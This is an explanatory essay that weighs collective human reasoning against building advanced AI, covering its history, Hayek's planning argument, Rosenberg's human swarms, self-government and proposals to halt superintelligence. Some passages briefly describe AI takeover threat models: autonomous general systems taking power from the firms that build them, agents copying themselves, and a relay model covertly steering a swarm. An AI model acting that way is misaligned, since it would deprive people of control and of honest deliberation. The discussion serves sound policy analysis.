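# Collective human reasoning as an alternative to building advanced AI

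## What the proposal is and what it would replace

Collective human reasoning is many people forming a judgement together, as when a jury reaches a verdict or thousands of volunteers keep an encyclopedia accurate. Some writers hold that society should take the money, talent and attention it now devotes to building AI that matches or exceeds human abilities and put them into this kind of reasoning instead. They differ a good deal in their reasons and in how far they would go.

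### The terms

A *collective reasoning institution* is a lasting arrangement of rules, incentives and tools by which many people form a joint judgement. In a criminal jury, for example, the jurors change from trial to trial, but the rules on what they may hear and how many of them must agree stay the same, and they shape much of how the jury reaches its verdict. A conversation among friends doesn't qualify, because it leaves no rules, incentives or tools for the next one.

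Researchers often use the wider term *collective intelligence*. *What is collective intelligence and what will we do about it?* (Malone, 2008), the text of a 2006 speech, defined it as "groups of individuals doing things collectively that seem intelligent", which includes families, companies and countries. The proposal concerns only arrangements that somebody could design, pay for and improve.

A procedure is *truth-tracking* if its answers tend to be right when there is a right answer, and change when the facts change. For example, two shop assistants use a truth-tracking procedure if they count the boxes on a shelf separately and recount when their totals differ. If someone removes a box, their answer drops by one, whereas an answer based on the manager's memory probably wouldn't change.

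An arrangement is *decentralised* if no single person or body decides what the group concludes. For example, buyers and sellers arrive at the going price of a second-hand bicycle without anyone setting it. A decentralised arrangement doesn't necessarily track the truth, since a rumour can spread with nobody in charge and still be false. Truth-tracking also doesn't require decentralisation, as the stock count would work well under a strict manager.

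*Advanced AI* here means AI built to match or exceed people across most intellectual work and to act with little supervision. It includes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field of interest. His definition appears in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, notes from a 2014 online reading group on his book.

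### Four jobs

What the proposal would replace depends on what advanced AI is for, and people disagree about that. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) reviews competing definitions of AGI and argues that each assumes a view of what is worth having. OpenAI's charter, which the paper quotes, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An older test measures progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Another, from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, is whether a machine can walk into an average American home and make coffee.

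Nobody expects a citizens' assembly to make coffee. If the point of AGI is to do most paid work, then better human reasoning could replace only a slice of it, and critics of the proposal would be right to call it a change of subject. But it is a serious candidate where the product of the work is a judgement. Four jobs of that kind cover most of what people hope for:

1. Discovery, meaning new proofs, mechanisms, drugs and designs. Science already does this collectively. *Amplifying Human Creativity and Problem Solving with AI Through Generative Collective Intelligence* (2025) describes the scientific method itself as a deliberative process.
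2. Forecasting, or putting probabilities on events before they happen. The human candidates are markets and panels of forecasters.
3. Settling disputed facts, such as whether a photograph is genuine or what forty conflicting studies add up to. Encyclopedias and fact-checking schemes do some of this now.
4. Making and coordinating public decisions, which means choosing on behalf of many people and then getting many bodies to act together. Elections, legislatures and citizens' assemblies are the existing machinery.

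These jobs differ in how easily anyone can check the answer. A computer can check a formal proof, and anyone can check a forecast once its date arrives. People may keep disputing a fact for years after good evidence is available. Public decisions often have no correct answer to check against, because part of what people are deciding is what they want. AI could therefore beat every human group at proofs and forecasts without settling who should decide where a motorway goes.

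### Three strengths of the proposal

The boldest version of the proposal is to halt the development of advanced AI and rely on human institutions to do the work it would have done. Its supporters need not give up AI altogether. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* proposes preventing the development of uncontrollable AGI and superintelligence, "at least for a while", and meanwhile building many other forms of AI and the institutions to manage them.

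A more moderate version leaves advanced AI legal but shifts a large share of funding and talent away from it. *How AI Fails Us* urges researchers and funders to make this shift. Because no lab has to stop, a shift is easier to begin than a halt. It is also easier to undo, since a lab that loses one backer may find another. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* similarly calls for large, coordinated investment in the human and institutional side of the AI transformation, although that money needn't come from AI budgets.

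The mildest version is to build both, with AI serving human reasoning. The survey *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a design by De Liddo and colleagues in which AI helps communities keep track of arguments, evidence and unresolved tensions over time and makes the trade-offs behind a decision easier to see, while people still make the judgements. The economist Glen Weyl's version treats AI as one part of a larger problem of democratic design, according to Columbia Data Science Institute's *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here and It's Social*. *Amplifying Human Creativity and Problem Solving with AI Through Generative Collective Intelligence* goes further and claims that human groups working with AI have far greater potential than human groups alone. If that is true, it counts against any halt to AI development broad enough to remove these tools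 too.

Halting and shifting are both forms of *substitution* because they move effort away from advanced AI so that human institutions do the work AI was expected to do. The option of building both treats AI and human reasoning as *complements*.

The three versions need different evidence, and a result that supports one may not help another. Someone who wants a halt has to show either that human institutions do the four jobs acceptably well, or that advanced AI is dangerous enough to justify doing them worse. Someone who wants a shift has to show that the next billion dollars would improve more judgements if it went to institutions than if it went to AI labs. The case for building both can hold even if AI beats unaided people at every job, provided that people with AI still do better than AI alone, or that people have reasons other than accuracy to go on deciding for themselves. Evidence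 that people forecast better with AI tools than without them, for example, would support building both but not a halt.

### Where the idea came from

The hope of using computers to strengthen human thought is about as old as AI research. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed a division of labour in which people set the goals, form the hypotheses and evaluate the results, while machines do the routine work in between. Licklider had a rough idea of the potential gain from a log he kept of his own working hours in 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, through tasks such as finding information, plotting graphs and teaching an assistant to plot them. He once spent several hours putting six experiments on speech intelligibility into comparable form, then needed a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. The log covers only one person,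 and he said he hoped he wasn't typical.

Licklider offered this partnership as an interim arrangement, not as a rival to AI. He conceded that machines might well outdo the brain at most things in the distant future. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would do much militarily significant thinking on their own by 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left about 15 years to use the partnership, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". Much of the present argument is about whether that interim is ending and whether people could choose to extend it.

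Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, had a larger ambition. His *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) set out to increase people's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems through artifacts, language, methods and training. A computer is only an artifact, so he thought a better computer without better methods and training would waste most of the opportunity. He also doubted that raw intelligence limits what people achieve. Dozens of disciplines could improve people's tools and methods, and he expected each improvement to lead to others. If he was right, people could achieve much more without becoming more intelligent, which is still one of the better reasons to take the proposal seriously.

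Engelbart's best-known claim about groups is that three people working together with his tools would be more than three times as effective as one person with them, and perhaps ten times as effective as three people without them. This claim deserves more caution because he did not measure either effect. A character makes it in a fictional dialogue, which Engelbart wrote to give readers a feel for a system that did not yet exist.

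But the collective part of the plan was there from the start. In *Boosting Our Collective IQ*, Engelbart (1995) traced his work to a commitment he made in 1951 to improve humanity's ability to deal with urgent and complex problems. He described the mouse, windowing systems and shared-screen conferencing as secondary products of that aim. People adopted these tools more readily than the programme itself.

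MIT launched the Center for Collective Intelligence under Thomas Malone in October 2006. Its founding question, which MIT's *Center for Collective Intelligence* still gives, is how to connect people and computers so that together they act more intelligently than any person, group or computer ever has. The question treats people and computers as complements.

In the field's most famous result, Anita Woolley and colleagues reported in 2010 that groups, like individuals, have something resembling general intelligence. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) describes the experiment, in which groups of three worked through five kinds of task, including visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one kind tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores. That factor was only weakly correlated with members'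 average IQ (0.15, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Groups tended to score higher when members took more equal turns in conversation and when they were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes.

Later evidence is mixed. A pooled analysis of 22 studies by researchers in Woolley's circle, covering 1,356 groups, supported the single factor, but it left out other teams' tests, most of which did not support it. Rowe and colleagues ran their own version with 85 students in 29 groups and found that two factors fitted better than one, though that is too few groups to settle the question. Results from groups of three are also weak evidence about institutions of thousands.

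Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists networks and organisations as one of five routes to superintelligence, alongside AI, whole brain emulation, biological enhancement and brain-computer interfaces, though he thought organisations hard to make more efficient. *SRG 4*, from the same reading group, lists the improvements he had in mind: better communication channels, well-aligned incentives, fewer bureaucratic failures and ways of pooling information. Bostrom called the end point of this route a *collective superintelligence*, a system of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing thinker or group.

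### AI in 2026

AI itself is becoming more collective. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) describes an intelligence explosion as already under way. The paper locates it in the debate inside a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in steps before it answers), in people and AI working together across the knowledge professions, and in AI agents that are beginning to copy themselves and collaborate at scale. It leaves open whether people will build social infrastructure good enough for what intelligence is becoming.

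*From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats human organisations as a model for how a large group of AGI agents might together become superintelligent. It leaves open how much near-identical models can gain from working together in the way that specialised people do. Human institutions therefore face competition from organised groups of machines as well as from single ones, and lessons about how to organise a group may help both people and machines.

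### Where the positions part

It is unclear whether group reasoning keeps improving as groups grow. *Superintelligence 5*, the reading group's notes on Bostrom's chapter on collective superintelligence, recorded no good answer to how much more intelligent human systems become as people join them, only studies of related topics such as team size, city size and scientific collaboration. The blog post *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) takes the falling returns of academic science as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't really scale. But science may also have become harder because the easy discoveries are gone, so falling returns don't prove much about groups.

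A group could improve with size and still do worse than AI, so the comparison with AI needs its own evidence. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) reports experiments that varied how capable artificial agents were and how their groups were organised. Better organisation helped when a group had usable shared information but combined it poorly. It lost its advantage when the signals were uninformative or impossible to check, or when a more capable agent could do the same work directly. Results from simulated agents can't be applied directly to human politics, but sceptics of the proposal predict that human groups will also lose their advantage when a more capable AI can do the same work.

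Another issue is *uptake*, which means whether those with power act on what a group has concluded. An assembly can reason well and produce a report that a ministry publishes but never acts on. Accuracy doesn't solve this problem, which also applies to AI advice.

It may also be impossible to shift effort from building advanced AI to improving collective human reasoning. *Hybrid Reasoning Systems That Prioritize and Enhance Human Intelligence* (2025), which is sympathetic to human reasoning, calls its enhancement "far from inevitable", given the momentum behind general AI and people's liking for easy, superficial thought. Even someone who believes that better institutions would be worth more than better models may have no idea how to get investors in data centres to pay for citizens' assemblies.

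## The case that intelligence is social and effort should move to cooperation

*How AI Fails Us*, a Harvard discussion paper from December 2021, makes the main argument for shifting money and talent away from advanced AI. Divya Siddarth, Daron Acemoglu, Danielle Allen, Kate Crawford, James Evans, Michael Jordan and Glen Weyl wrote it. Siddarth, Crawford and Weyl had posts at Microsoft, which was funding OpenAI at the time. The paper's alternative is *digital plurality*, meaning technology that helps people cooperate across their differences, in place of machine intelligence that works on its own.

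They think neural networks have real uses, but they object to the goal of exceeding human abilities as fast as possible and to the share of investment that goes towards it. By 2020, AI received more than half of all venture investment in digital technology.

### Competition, autonomy and centralisation

The paper identifies three commitments in the mission statements of the leading labs, such as DeepMind's "Solve intelligence, then use that to solve everything else", and criticizes each.

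The objection to *human competition* is mostly economic. Labs measure progress by whether a machine matches a person at some task. A machine much worse than people replaces nobody, and the seven think that one far better than people also tends to do work nobody was doing. Machines near human level displace workers and add little, so a lab that aims for parity has chosen the least productive target. Their example of good AI is AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, because computers were already better than people at that problem and the answers help medical researchers. The argument fits protein folding, which few people did for a living, better than it fits translation, where a machine far better than people would leave even less reason to hire them.

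As evidence of harm, the paper cites an estimate by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that automation accounts for 50 to 70 per cent of the rise in American wage inequality over recent decades. It also says this automation didn't use the tools people now call AI, so the estimate is a reason to worry about automation in general and only indirectly about language models.

The argument against *autonomy* is that intelligence belongs more to societies than to individuals. Early humans had modern bodies and brains, but they improved their stone tools very slowly while they lacked institutions for communicating and remembering together. So a machine with anything like human intelligence would depend on its connections to others. A machine that pursues a fixed goal alone is also subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimises for it.

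The stone tools are good evidence that people need a culture to be clever, but weaker evidence about language models, which absorb much of written culture in training. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) places such models in the history of earlier information systems that transformed society. Even if intelligence is social in origin, it could still run on a machine that works alone for days.

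*Centralisation*, according to the paper, follows from the other two. If a lab wants credit for a machine that works without people, it will put as much money as possible into the machine and involve as few people as possible. The paper's example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI developed with a staff of about 150 and $1 billion that Microsoft invested in one year. The seven estimate that this is roughly the ratio of Soviet investment to staff at Gosplan, the state planning agency, in 1975. The comparison is loose, since Gosplan's staff were directing an economy and OpenAI's were building a product. The seven mean it seriously, though, and paraphrase DeepMind's mission as to "solve central planning" and then trust the planners with everything else.

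### What the paper would fund

The seven would replace these commitments with *complementarity*, *participation* and *mutualism*. Complementarity means technology adds to what people and organisations already do. Participation means the people a technology affects help to set its goals. Mutualism means many different approaches develop side by side and build on one another.

Under the more specific recommendations, researchers would give up automating labour as a goal and would measure each new technology's effect on jobs after its introduction. Communities whose data trained a model would get public credit, a collective say in its design and use, and a share of any profits. Companies would report how their technology shifts economic and political power, alongside the environmental and governance figures they already publish.

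The paper is vaguer about money. It recommends that funders move from general intelligence to research on data collaboration, how machines can best complement people, participatory design and what it calls social technology. Its examples of success include Taiwan's digital democracy and Wikipedia. It names no sums and doesn't rank these research programmes. The seven also write that they cannot offer any empirical measure of the programmes' combined value because existing research doesn't try to measure value of that kind, which they call "part of the point".

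The paper may be right that league tables miss what matters. But it gives a funder with a billion dollars no way to compare what the money would do in an AI lab with what it would do in a citizens' platform. It makes a good case for looking at neglected projects, but an incomplete one for a shift of a particular size.

### Where the paper was wrong about AI

Several of the paper's claims about the usefulness of AI have failed. It predicted that the pursuit of human parity would produce "brittle technology" and argued that the focus on automation faced "rapidly diminishing returns". The paper also found little support for the idea that intelligence is a single general quality that applies to every problem, and predicted that different structures would be vastly better at different tasks.

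*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, was writing over 90 per cent of the company's codebase and speeding up work on its successor. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) of Axios described major breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning, including one by Anthropic on a "Holy Grail" problem. These returns are not diminishing rapidly, and they come from general systems. An essay in Boston Review (2024) had already observed that the critics who enjoyed listing reasons why AI would never succeed were in crisis.

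The paper's praise for Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers, has held up especially poorly. The paper called Copilot a break from the GPT-3 approach because it worked alongside people. Five years later, AI was writing nearly all the code at one leading company. A tool that complements workers can come to replace much of their work just by improving, so complementarity is hard to use as a rule for deciding what to fund.

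The failure of these predictions doesn't refute everything in the paper. It also claimed that AI brings little broad prosperity, and a lab's own code output can't settle whether that is true. The worry about concentrated power becomes stronger if AI works well. The paper's case now has to rest on arguments that hold even when machines are very capable, and the best known of these is about planning.

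### Hayek's argument against the planner

In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, replied that no board could ever have the information. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Using resources well depends on facts about particular places and moments, such as which ship is about to sail half empty or which machine is standing idle.
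2. Many different people hold these facts, in fragments that are incomplete and often contradict each other.
3. A central office can collect the facts only as statistics, which lump together things whose differences may matter to the decision.
4. Circumstances change daily, so the office would also be too slow. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), which reconstructs the argument, treats this problem of reaction time as separate from the problem of collection.
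5. The decision should therefore rest with the person on the spot.
6. That person still has to fit in with everyone else, and prices make this possible with very little information. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise. They needn't know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin.

*How AI Fails Us* makes much the same argument as Hayek, without naming him, and extends it to AI. It says that a small group of engineers who build one intelligence to solve everybody's problems will fail for the same reasons as a central planner. Soviet planners, it points out, ended up leaving many decisions to people lower down because they couldn't see or act on all the details.

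The planning argument does not extend to every centrally built model, because a company can build a model and leave the decisions to its users. If a million shopkeepers consult the same model about their stock, each still decides what to order. The argument applies when the company or the model makes the decisions, or when everyone follows the model's advice so closely that it is effectively deciding for them.

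Hayek also limited his argument to knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place, and allowed that a body of well-chosen experts might be best placed to command *scientific* knowledge. His argument therefore gives little reason to expect human institutions to beat AI at finding proofs or drugs. It is much more relevant to coordinating what millions of people do.

### When a machine can read the local facts

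*Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) distinguishes where information is held from where it is processed. The information behind collective decisions is almost always scattered, but the processing can be anything from fully central to fully distributed. So scattered facts don't rule out a central decision. Hayek's argument also assumes that a centre can't collect the facts in enough detail or in time, and AI changes both limits.

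Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI turns local knowledge into something a headquarters can own, in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but machine learning on detailed sales data can now give Walmart's head office the advantage.

They build a model with a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. Suppose that a little extra effort by one manager is worth 1 when she and headquarters use only her own café. It is worth λ (at least 1) when headquarters directs both cafés together, and a fraction α when she works alone. The parties share the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule that pays each of them their average contribution across the possible teams. Most of the manager's incentive to make the effort is then the same whoever owns the cafés. The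 part that differs is λ/6 if headquarters owns them and 1/6 + α/2 if she owns hers. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when

λ > 1 + 3α.

A manager who could get half the value alone (α = 0.5) would work harder under central ownership if coordination multiplied the value of her effort by more than 2.5. Headquarters always has at least as much incentive to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership may be better even with a smaller multiplier.

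This result assumes that headquarters can use what the managers know. If the managers can't pass on their knowledge, owning the second café adds nothing to what headquarters and the first manager can do together, and local ownership is always better. This is the model's version of Hayek's conclusion. It depends on the knowledge staying with the managers, so AI that records and transfers that knowledge restores the case for central control.

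In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies that knowledge could just as well flow the other way. In many franchises, headquarters has the expertise in marketing and supply chains, while local managers follow a manual. With good enough AI, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without the chain. By late 2024, 40 per cent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI, so the tools are not confined to head offices. Goldfarb also has "quibbles" with the jump from a model of firms to conclusions about whole economies. His reply is persuasive as long as the best systems stay widely available, but much less so if a few companies keep their strongest models to themselves, as some now do.

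Acemoglu (2023), who co-wrote the 2021 paper, raises the same question about Hayek's argument. He writes that central control would still be dangerous even if an AI could do all the market's calculations. A lack of information didn't cause the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible. *The Turing Trap* (2022) argues that no single brain could hold the knowledge needed to run even a medium-sized business, so knowledge had to be spread out, and economic and political power spread with it. If machines can hold that knowledge in one place, power may become concentrated too.

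Acemoglu also replies that Hayek cared about how information is created as well as how it is processed. An AI can collect data from tills and sensors, but it can't collect a preference that someone will form only next month, after arguing with the neighbours about a new road. People also have reasons to misreport what they know. A factory manager who expects a harder target next year will understate what the plant can do, however good head office's software is.

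Hayek's argument is therefore weaker, but it still supports leaving decisions with people where the facts depend on their choices or their honesty. It no longer shows that a central system cannot know enough about stocks, routes and customers. Acemoglu's point about power would hold even if such a system knew everything.

### Superintelligence as something we already have

Weyl has since gone further than the 2021 paper. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports a November 2025 lecture in which he said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in "corporations, democracies, religions, cultures", because these can do things no person can do alone. That December, he told a Columbia audience that "we are the superintelligence", according to the Columbia Data Science Institute.

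Calling today's corporations and democracies superintelligent mostly redefines the term. Bostrom's collective superintelligence has to far outperform any existing thinker or group, and corporations and democracies are among those existing groups. Weyl compares them only with a single person, which is a far lower bar. Luke Drago makes the more careful claim that markets and similar systems are "narrowly superintelligent", meaning that people in them perform far better together than the same people could without them. Hardly anyone would dispute that, but it doesn't follow that such systems can do the work people expect from AI.

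Weyl has a substantive theory of how groups act together. He thinks they depend on *common knowledge*, which is what everyone knows that everyone else knows. In the story of the emperor's new clothes, each person can see that the emperor is naked, but nobody can act on it until a child laughs in public. Even well-informed people can fail to act together because they misjudge what others believe. To remedy this, he proposes labeling social media posts with the communities that endorse or reject them. Researchers could test whether such labels correct people's beliefs about their opponents, and the result would matter whether or not democracies count as superintelligent.

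He also claims that AI systems cut off from people are both dangerous and not very useful, because they lack the feedback that would keep them stable. The danger is a serious possibility. It is harder to believe that such systems would not be very useful now that AI can write most of a company's software, although people there still choose what to build.

### Rosenberg's human swarms

Louis Rosenberg, a technologist, wants to build a new collective superintelligence rather than describe existing institutions as one. In a guest post for VentureBeat, he presented this as safer than building AI that might not share human values. He founded Unanimous AI in 2014 to develop his method and sells the resulting product, so his account of the method's results is partly an advertisement.

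Rosenberg's early system let hundreds of people answer a question by pulling a puck around a screen together while software estimated how strongly each person felt. In 2016 a CBS reporter challenged him to predict the first four horses in the Kentucky Derby, in order. She bet $20 on the group's answer and won about $11,000, at odds of 540 to 1. Rosenberg admits to some luck but insists that the win "was not random chance". One race can't show that, because somebody who makes many public predictions will sometimes hit a long shot, and people will remember that one. A fair test would look at all the predictions, including the losing bets.

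The newer version uses conversation. Discussion works best among four to seven people, so the system splits a large group into small ones. An AI agent in each group summarises what its members say and relays the summary to a neighbouring group as a participant would. In one study, 240 people looked at a photograph of a jar holding 659 gumballs and estimated the number. They answered first as individuals in a survey and then in 47 linked groups that had four minutes to talk.

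| Method | Error (gumballs) | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual | 361 | 55 |
| ChatGPT 4.0 | 279 | 42 |
| Average of all 240 guesses | 163 | 25 |
| Linked conversations | 82 | 12 |

Halving the error of a simple average is a good result, but the test used only one jar. Some of the gain may have come from participants thinking about the photograph twice. There was also no comparison group that talked in the ordinary way, so it is unclear how much the AI agents contributed. Rosenberg says dozens of academic studies support the older puck method, in fields from financial forecasting to medical diagnosis, but gives no figures for them. His claim that the conversational version could work for two million people goes far beyond the evidence from a test on 240.

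Rosenberg's safety argument, that human values are built in because people do the reasoning, also needs more work. Crowds have wanted terrible things, and in his system language models select which remarks to pass from one group to the next. A model that passed on some views more faithfully than others could steer the whole swarm without anyone in it noticing. He says recent language models made the design possible, so his proposal suits people who want AI to serve human groups more than people who want to stop building AI.

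### Deciding for ourselves

Suppose that a machine did make better public decisions than any human group. The argument from self-government is that people should still make them.

One argument for leaving decisions to people is that a machine can't be more correct than a town about what the town wants. Another is that better judgment doesn't confer authority. Your neighbour may be wiser with money than you are, but that gives her no right to run your bank account. A third is that people who stop making decisions may lose the knowledge they need to tell whether the machine still serves them, which would make it harder to take back control. *How AI Fails Us* similarly argues that democratic processes require participation, understanding and a real ability to affect outcomes, and that opaque systems take these away.

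The opposing case is strongest where lives are at stake. If AI prevents disasters better than any person, refusing to use it starts to look unethical. The right to make your own mistakes is also weaker when they harm others. If a town votes for the worse flood plan, some of the people who voted against it may drown. And people who govern themselves already delegate decisions to others, such as pilots and central bankers. So I think a lot depends on whether they could take power back from a system much more capable than they are.

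AI companies quarreled publicly over this in November 2026. Mills reported in Axios, from unnamed sources, that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would "really want to turn it over" to AI where lives and safety are at stake. Amodei had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman defended human agency.

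Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a central authority made decisions more efficiently, that wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. He distinguished AI that governs from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

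The earlier remarks and the denial can both be sincere, since most of the examples he gives are tasks. The evidence about opinion inside Anthropic is second-hand, and Anthropic says it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. But the quarrel does show that leaders of competing labs all say in public that people should govern, so that principle doesn't distinguish those who would build advanced AI from those who wouldn't. The principle also covers only some of the work people want AI for. Using a machine to find a proof, for example, doesn't take away anyone's right to self-government.

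Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks will be hard to maintain in practice. If a welfare office let an AI handle every claim from start to finish, parliament would still write the rules, and each claim would be only a task. But the rules would leave gaps, and the way the AI filled them would become the policy for claimants. People would still be governing only if someone noticed the pattern in its decisions, argued about it and had the power to change it.

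## The case for halting advanced AI and improving human judgement first

*How AI Fails Us* doubted that general AI would be much use. Other critics want to halt its development because they expect it to work extremely well, so AI's recent successes strengthen their case. These critics disagree about how to use the time a halt would provide. Some would improve the tools and institutions people reason with, while others would try to make people more intelligent.

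### Closing the gates

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) takes the letters of AGI to stand for autonomy (acting without much oversight), generality (handling a wide range of tasks) and intelligence (being good at them). People have all three, but most machines have lacked at least one. AlphaGo is brilliant at Go but can't do anything else. A self-driving car is autonomous, but it only drives. A chatbot that only answers questions, on any subject, is general and intelligent without being autonomous.

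Aguirre thinks the most dangerous systems are those that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A narrow system stays within its field however capable it is, and a passive one leaves the action to a person who can refuse. A system with all three traits could pursue a goal in any field without asking anyone, and could replace a whole company as easily as a single clerk. He expects the firms and states racing to own such systems to end up handing power to the systems. Making them obedient wouldn't remove every risk, since a crime syndicate could use them as tireless experts.

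He would therefore block the development of full AGI and superintelligence, mainly through limits on computing power and strict legal liability, and build what he calls Tool AI instead. He thinks people would lose "surprisingly little". AlphaFold, for example, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation GPT-4 did. He considers slower progress on cures a real loss, but people could still build AGI later, and they may not get a second chance if they build it too early.

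The limits that define Tool AI are hard to maintain. Aguirre admits that greatly increasing one of the three properties tends to raise the others, and developers can turn a passive language model into an agent by adding fairly simple software around it. He also thought tools were probably manageable only if they stayed about as powerful as the best systems of March 2025. Models have become much more capable since then, so enforcing that limit may now mean taking away systems that people already use, which is harder than not building them.

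Aguirre finds existing institutions for public reasoning slow, distrusted and often captured by special interests, but he wants to repair most of them. He proposes AI that traces a claim back through the analysis to the original data, so that people can see how it is known. AI could also look for ways out of problems such as antibiotic resistance, where whoever acts first is at a disadvantage. His most ambitious idea is to let someone "talk to a city" through a system that has absorbed the views and experiences of millions of residents. He says that current AI can do this sort of work but that markets won't fund it. He offers pilot projects as illustrations, not results, so the essay gives a reason to try these tools but little evidence about how much they would improve judgement.

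### A ban, then more intelligent people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in the online *Resources for Chapter 13*, they call for a long global ban on developing advanced AI. They don't think it can last forever, because researchers would eventually find much cheaper ways to build AI, or some rogue group would evade the ban (*Can a monitoring regime last forever?*). They therefore see a need for another solution, and the one they find most promising is to use biotechnology to make some people much more intelligent.

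*Why would making humans smarter help?* begins with the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI reliably want what people want. Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem has a solution, but that people can't yet tell a real solution from one that merely feels right. Alchemists had the same trouble with recipes for gold. Scientists can usually correct such mistakes after a failed experiment, but a failed superintelligence would leave nobody alive to learn from it. Einstein, by contrast, worked out general relativity from very little evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people somewhat smarter than him would notice their own rationalising and would be right whenever they expected to be. These people would also have ordinary human feelings, which nobody knows how to give a machine.

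Brilliance is far from a guarantee of reliable self-doubt. Einstein spent about three decades on a unified theory of physics that never worked. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are very uncertain whether the plan would work, and they recommend it as one option among several. The plan has little independent support. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), a blog post arguing that human intelligence amplification would lower the risk of extinction, starts its list of reasons with "Partly, it's because Yudkowsky says so".

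Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* calls Yudkowsky and Soares's outlook eugenic and accuses them of hiding that they ultimately want superintelligence. But they say openly on their website that humanity should build it eventually. The eugenics charge is harder to dismiss, because somebody would have to decide whom to enhance. They suggest starting with visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly, and placing them in a well-designed institution with good incentives. The plan therefore depends on the kind of institution they have little faith in.

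*Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely* rejects the idea of one international laboratory working under a worldwide ban. It argues that bringing researchers together won't help if none of them knows how to make AI safe, just as pooling alchemists doesn't produce gold. It also warns that the laboratory's leaders would see approving research as their job, yet would have to refuse thousands of tempting proposals over decades. The paper suggests that "three delays seems to be the human limit", and gives two examples. Operators at Chernobyl had already tried their safety test three times when they ran the fatal one in 1986, and NASA had put off the Challenger launch three times in quick succession before the shuttle was destroyed.

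Two disasters can't establish a limit like that. Yudkowsky and Soares picked them because they ended badly, and few people remember the launches that flew safely after managers repeatedly postponed them. They also say they are less confident about bureaucracies than about machine intelligence. Still, the pressure they describe is real, and it would affect any institution that had to keep saying no while others promised cures for cancer.

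Distrusting institutions is in some tension with asking them for a worldwide ban. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a ban needs much less judgement than running a laboratory, because refusing all experiments is simpler than deciding which are safe. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* they hope fear will motivate governments, since a government that understood the danger would want a treaty to save its own people's lives. But governments would first have to understand and believe the warning, which also requires collective judgement.

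### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement that people with very different views of the future could sign. As quoted in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, it calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that the work will be done "safely and controllably". A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that the statement called for a ban, unlike a 2023 open letter that requested a temporary pause.

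Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians of left and right. A comment on plex (2025), *Statement on Superintelligence*, cites polling in which 64 per cent of respondents wanted no superhuman AI until someone proves it safe, and 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. These answers show which way people lean, though respondents give up nothing by telling a pollster that a product should be safe.

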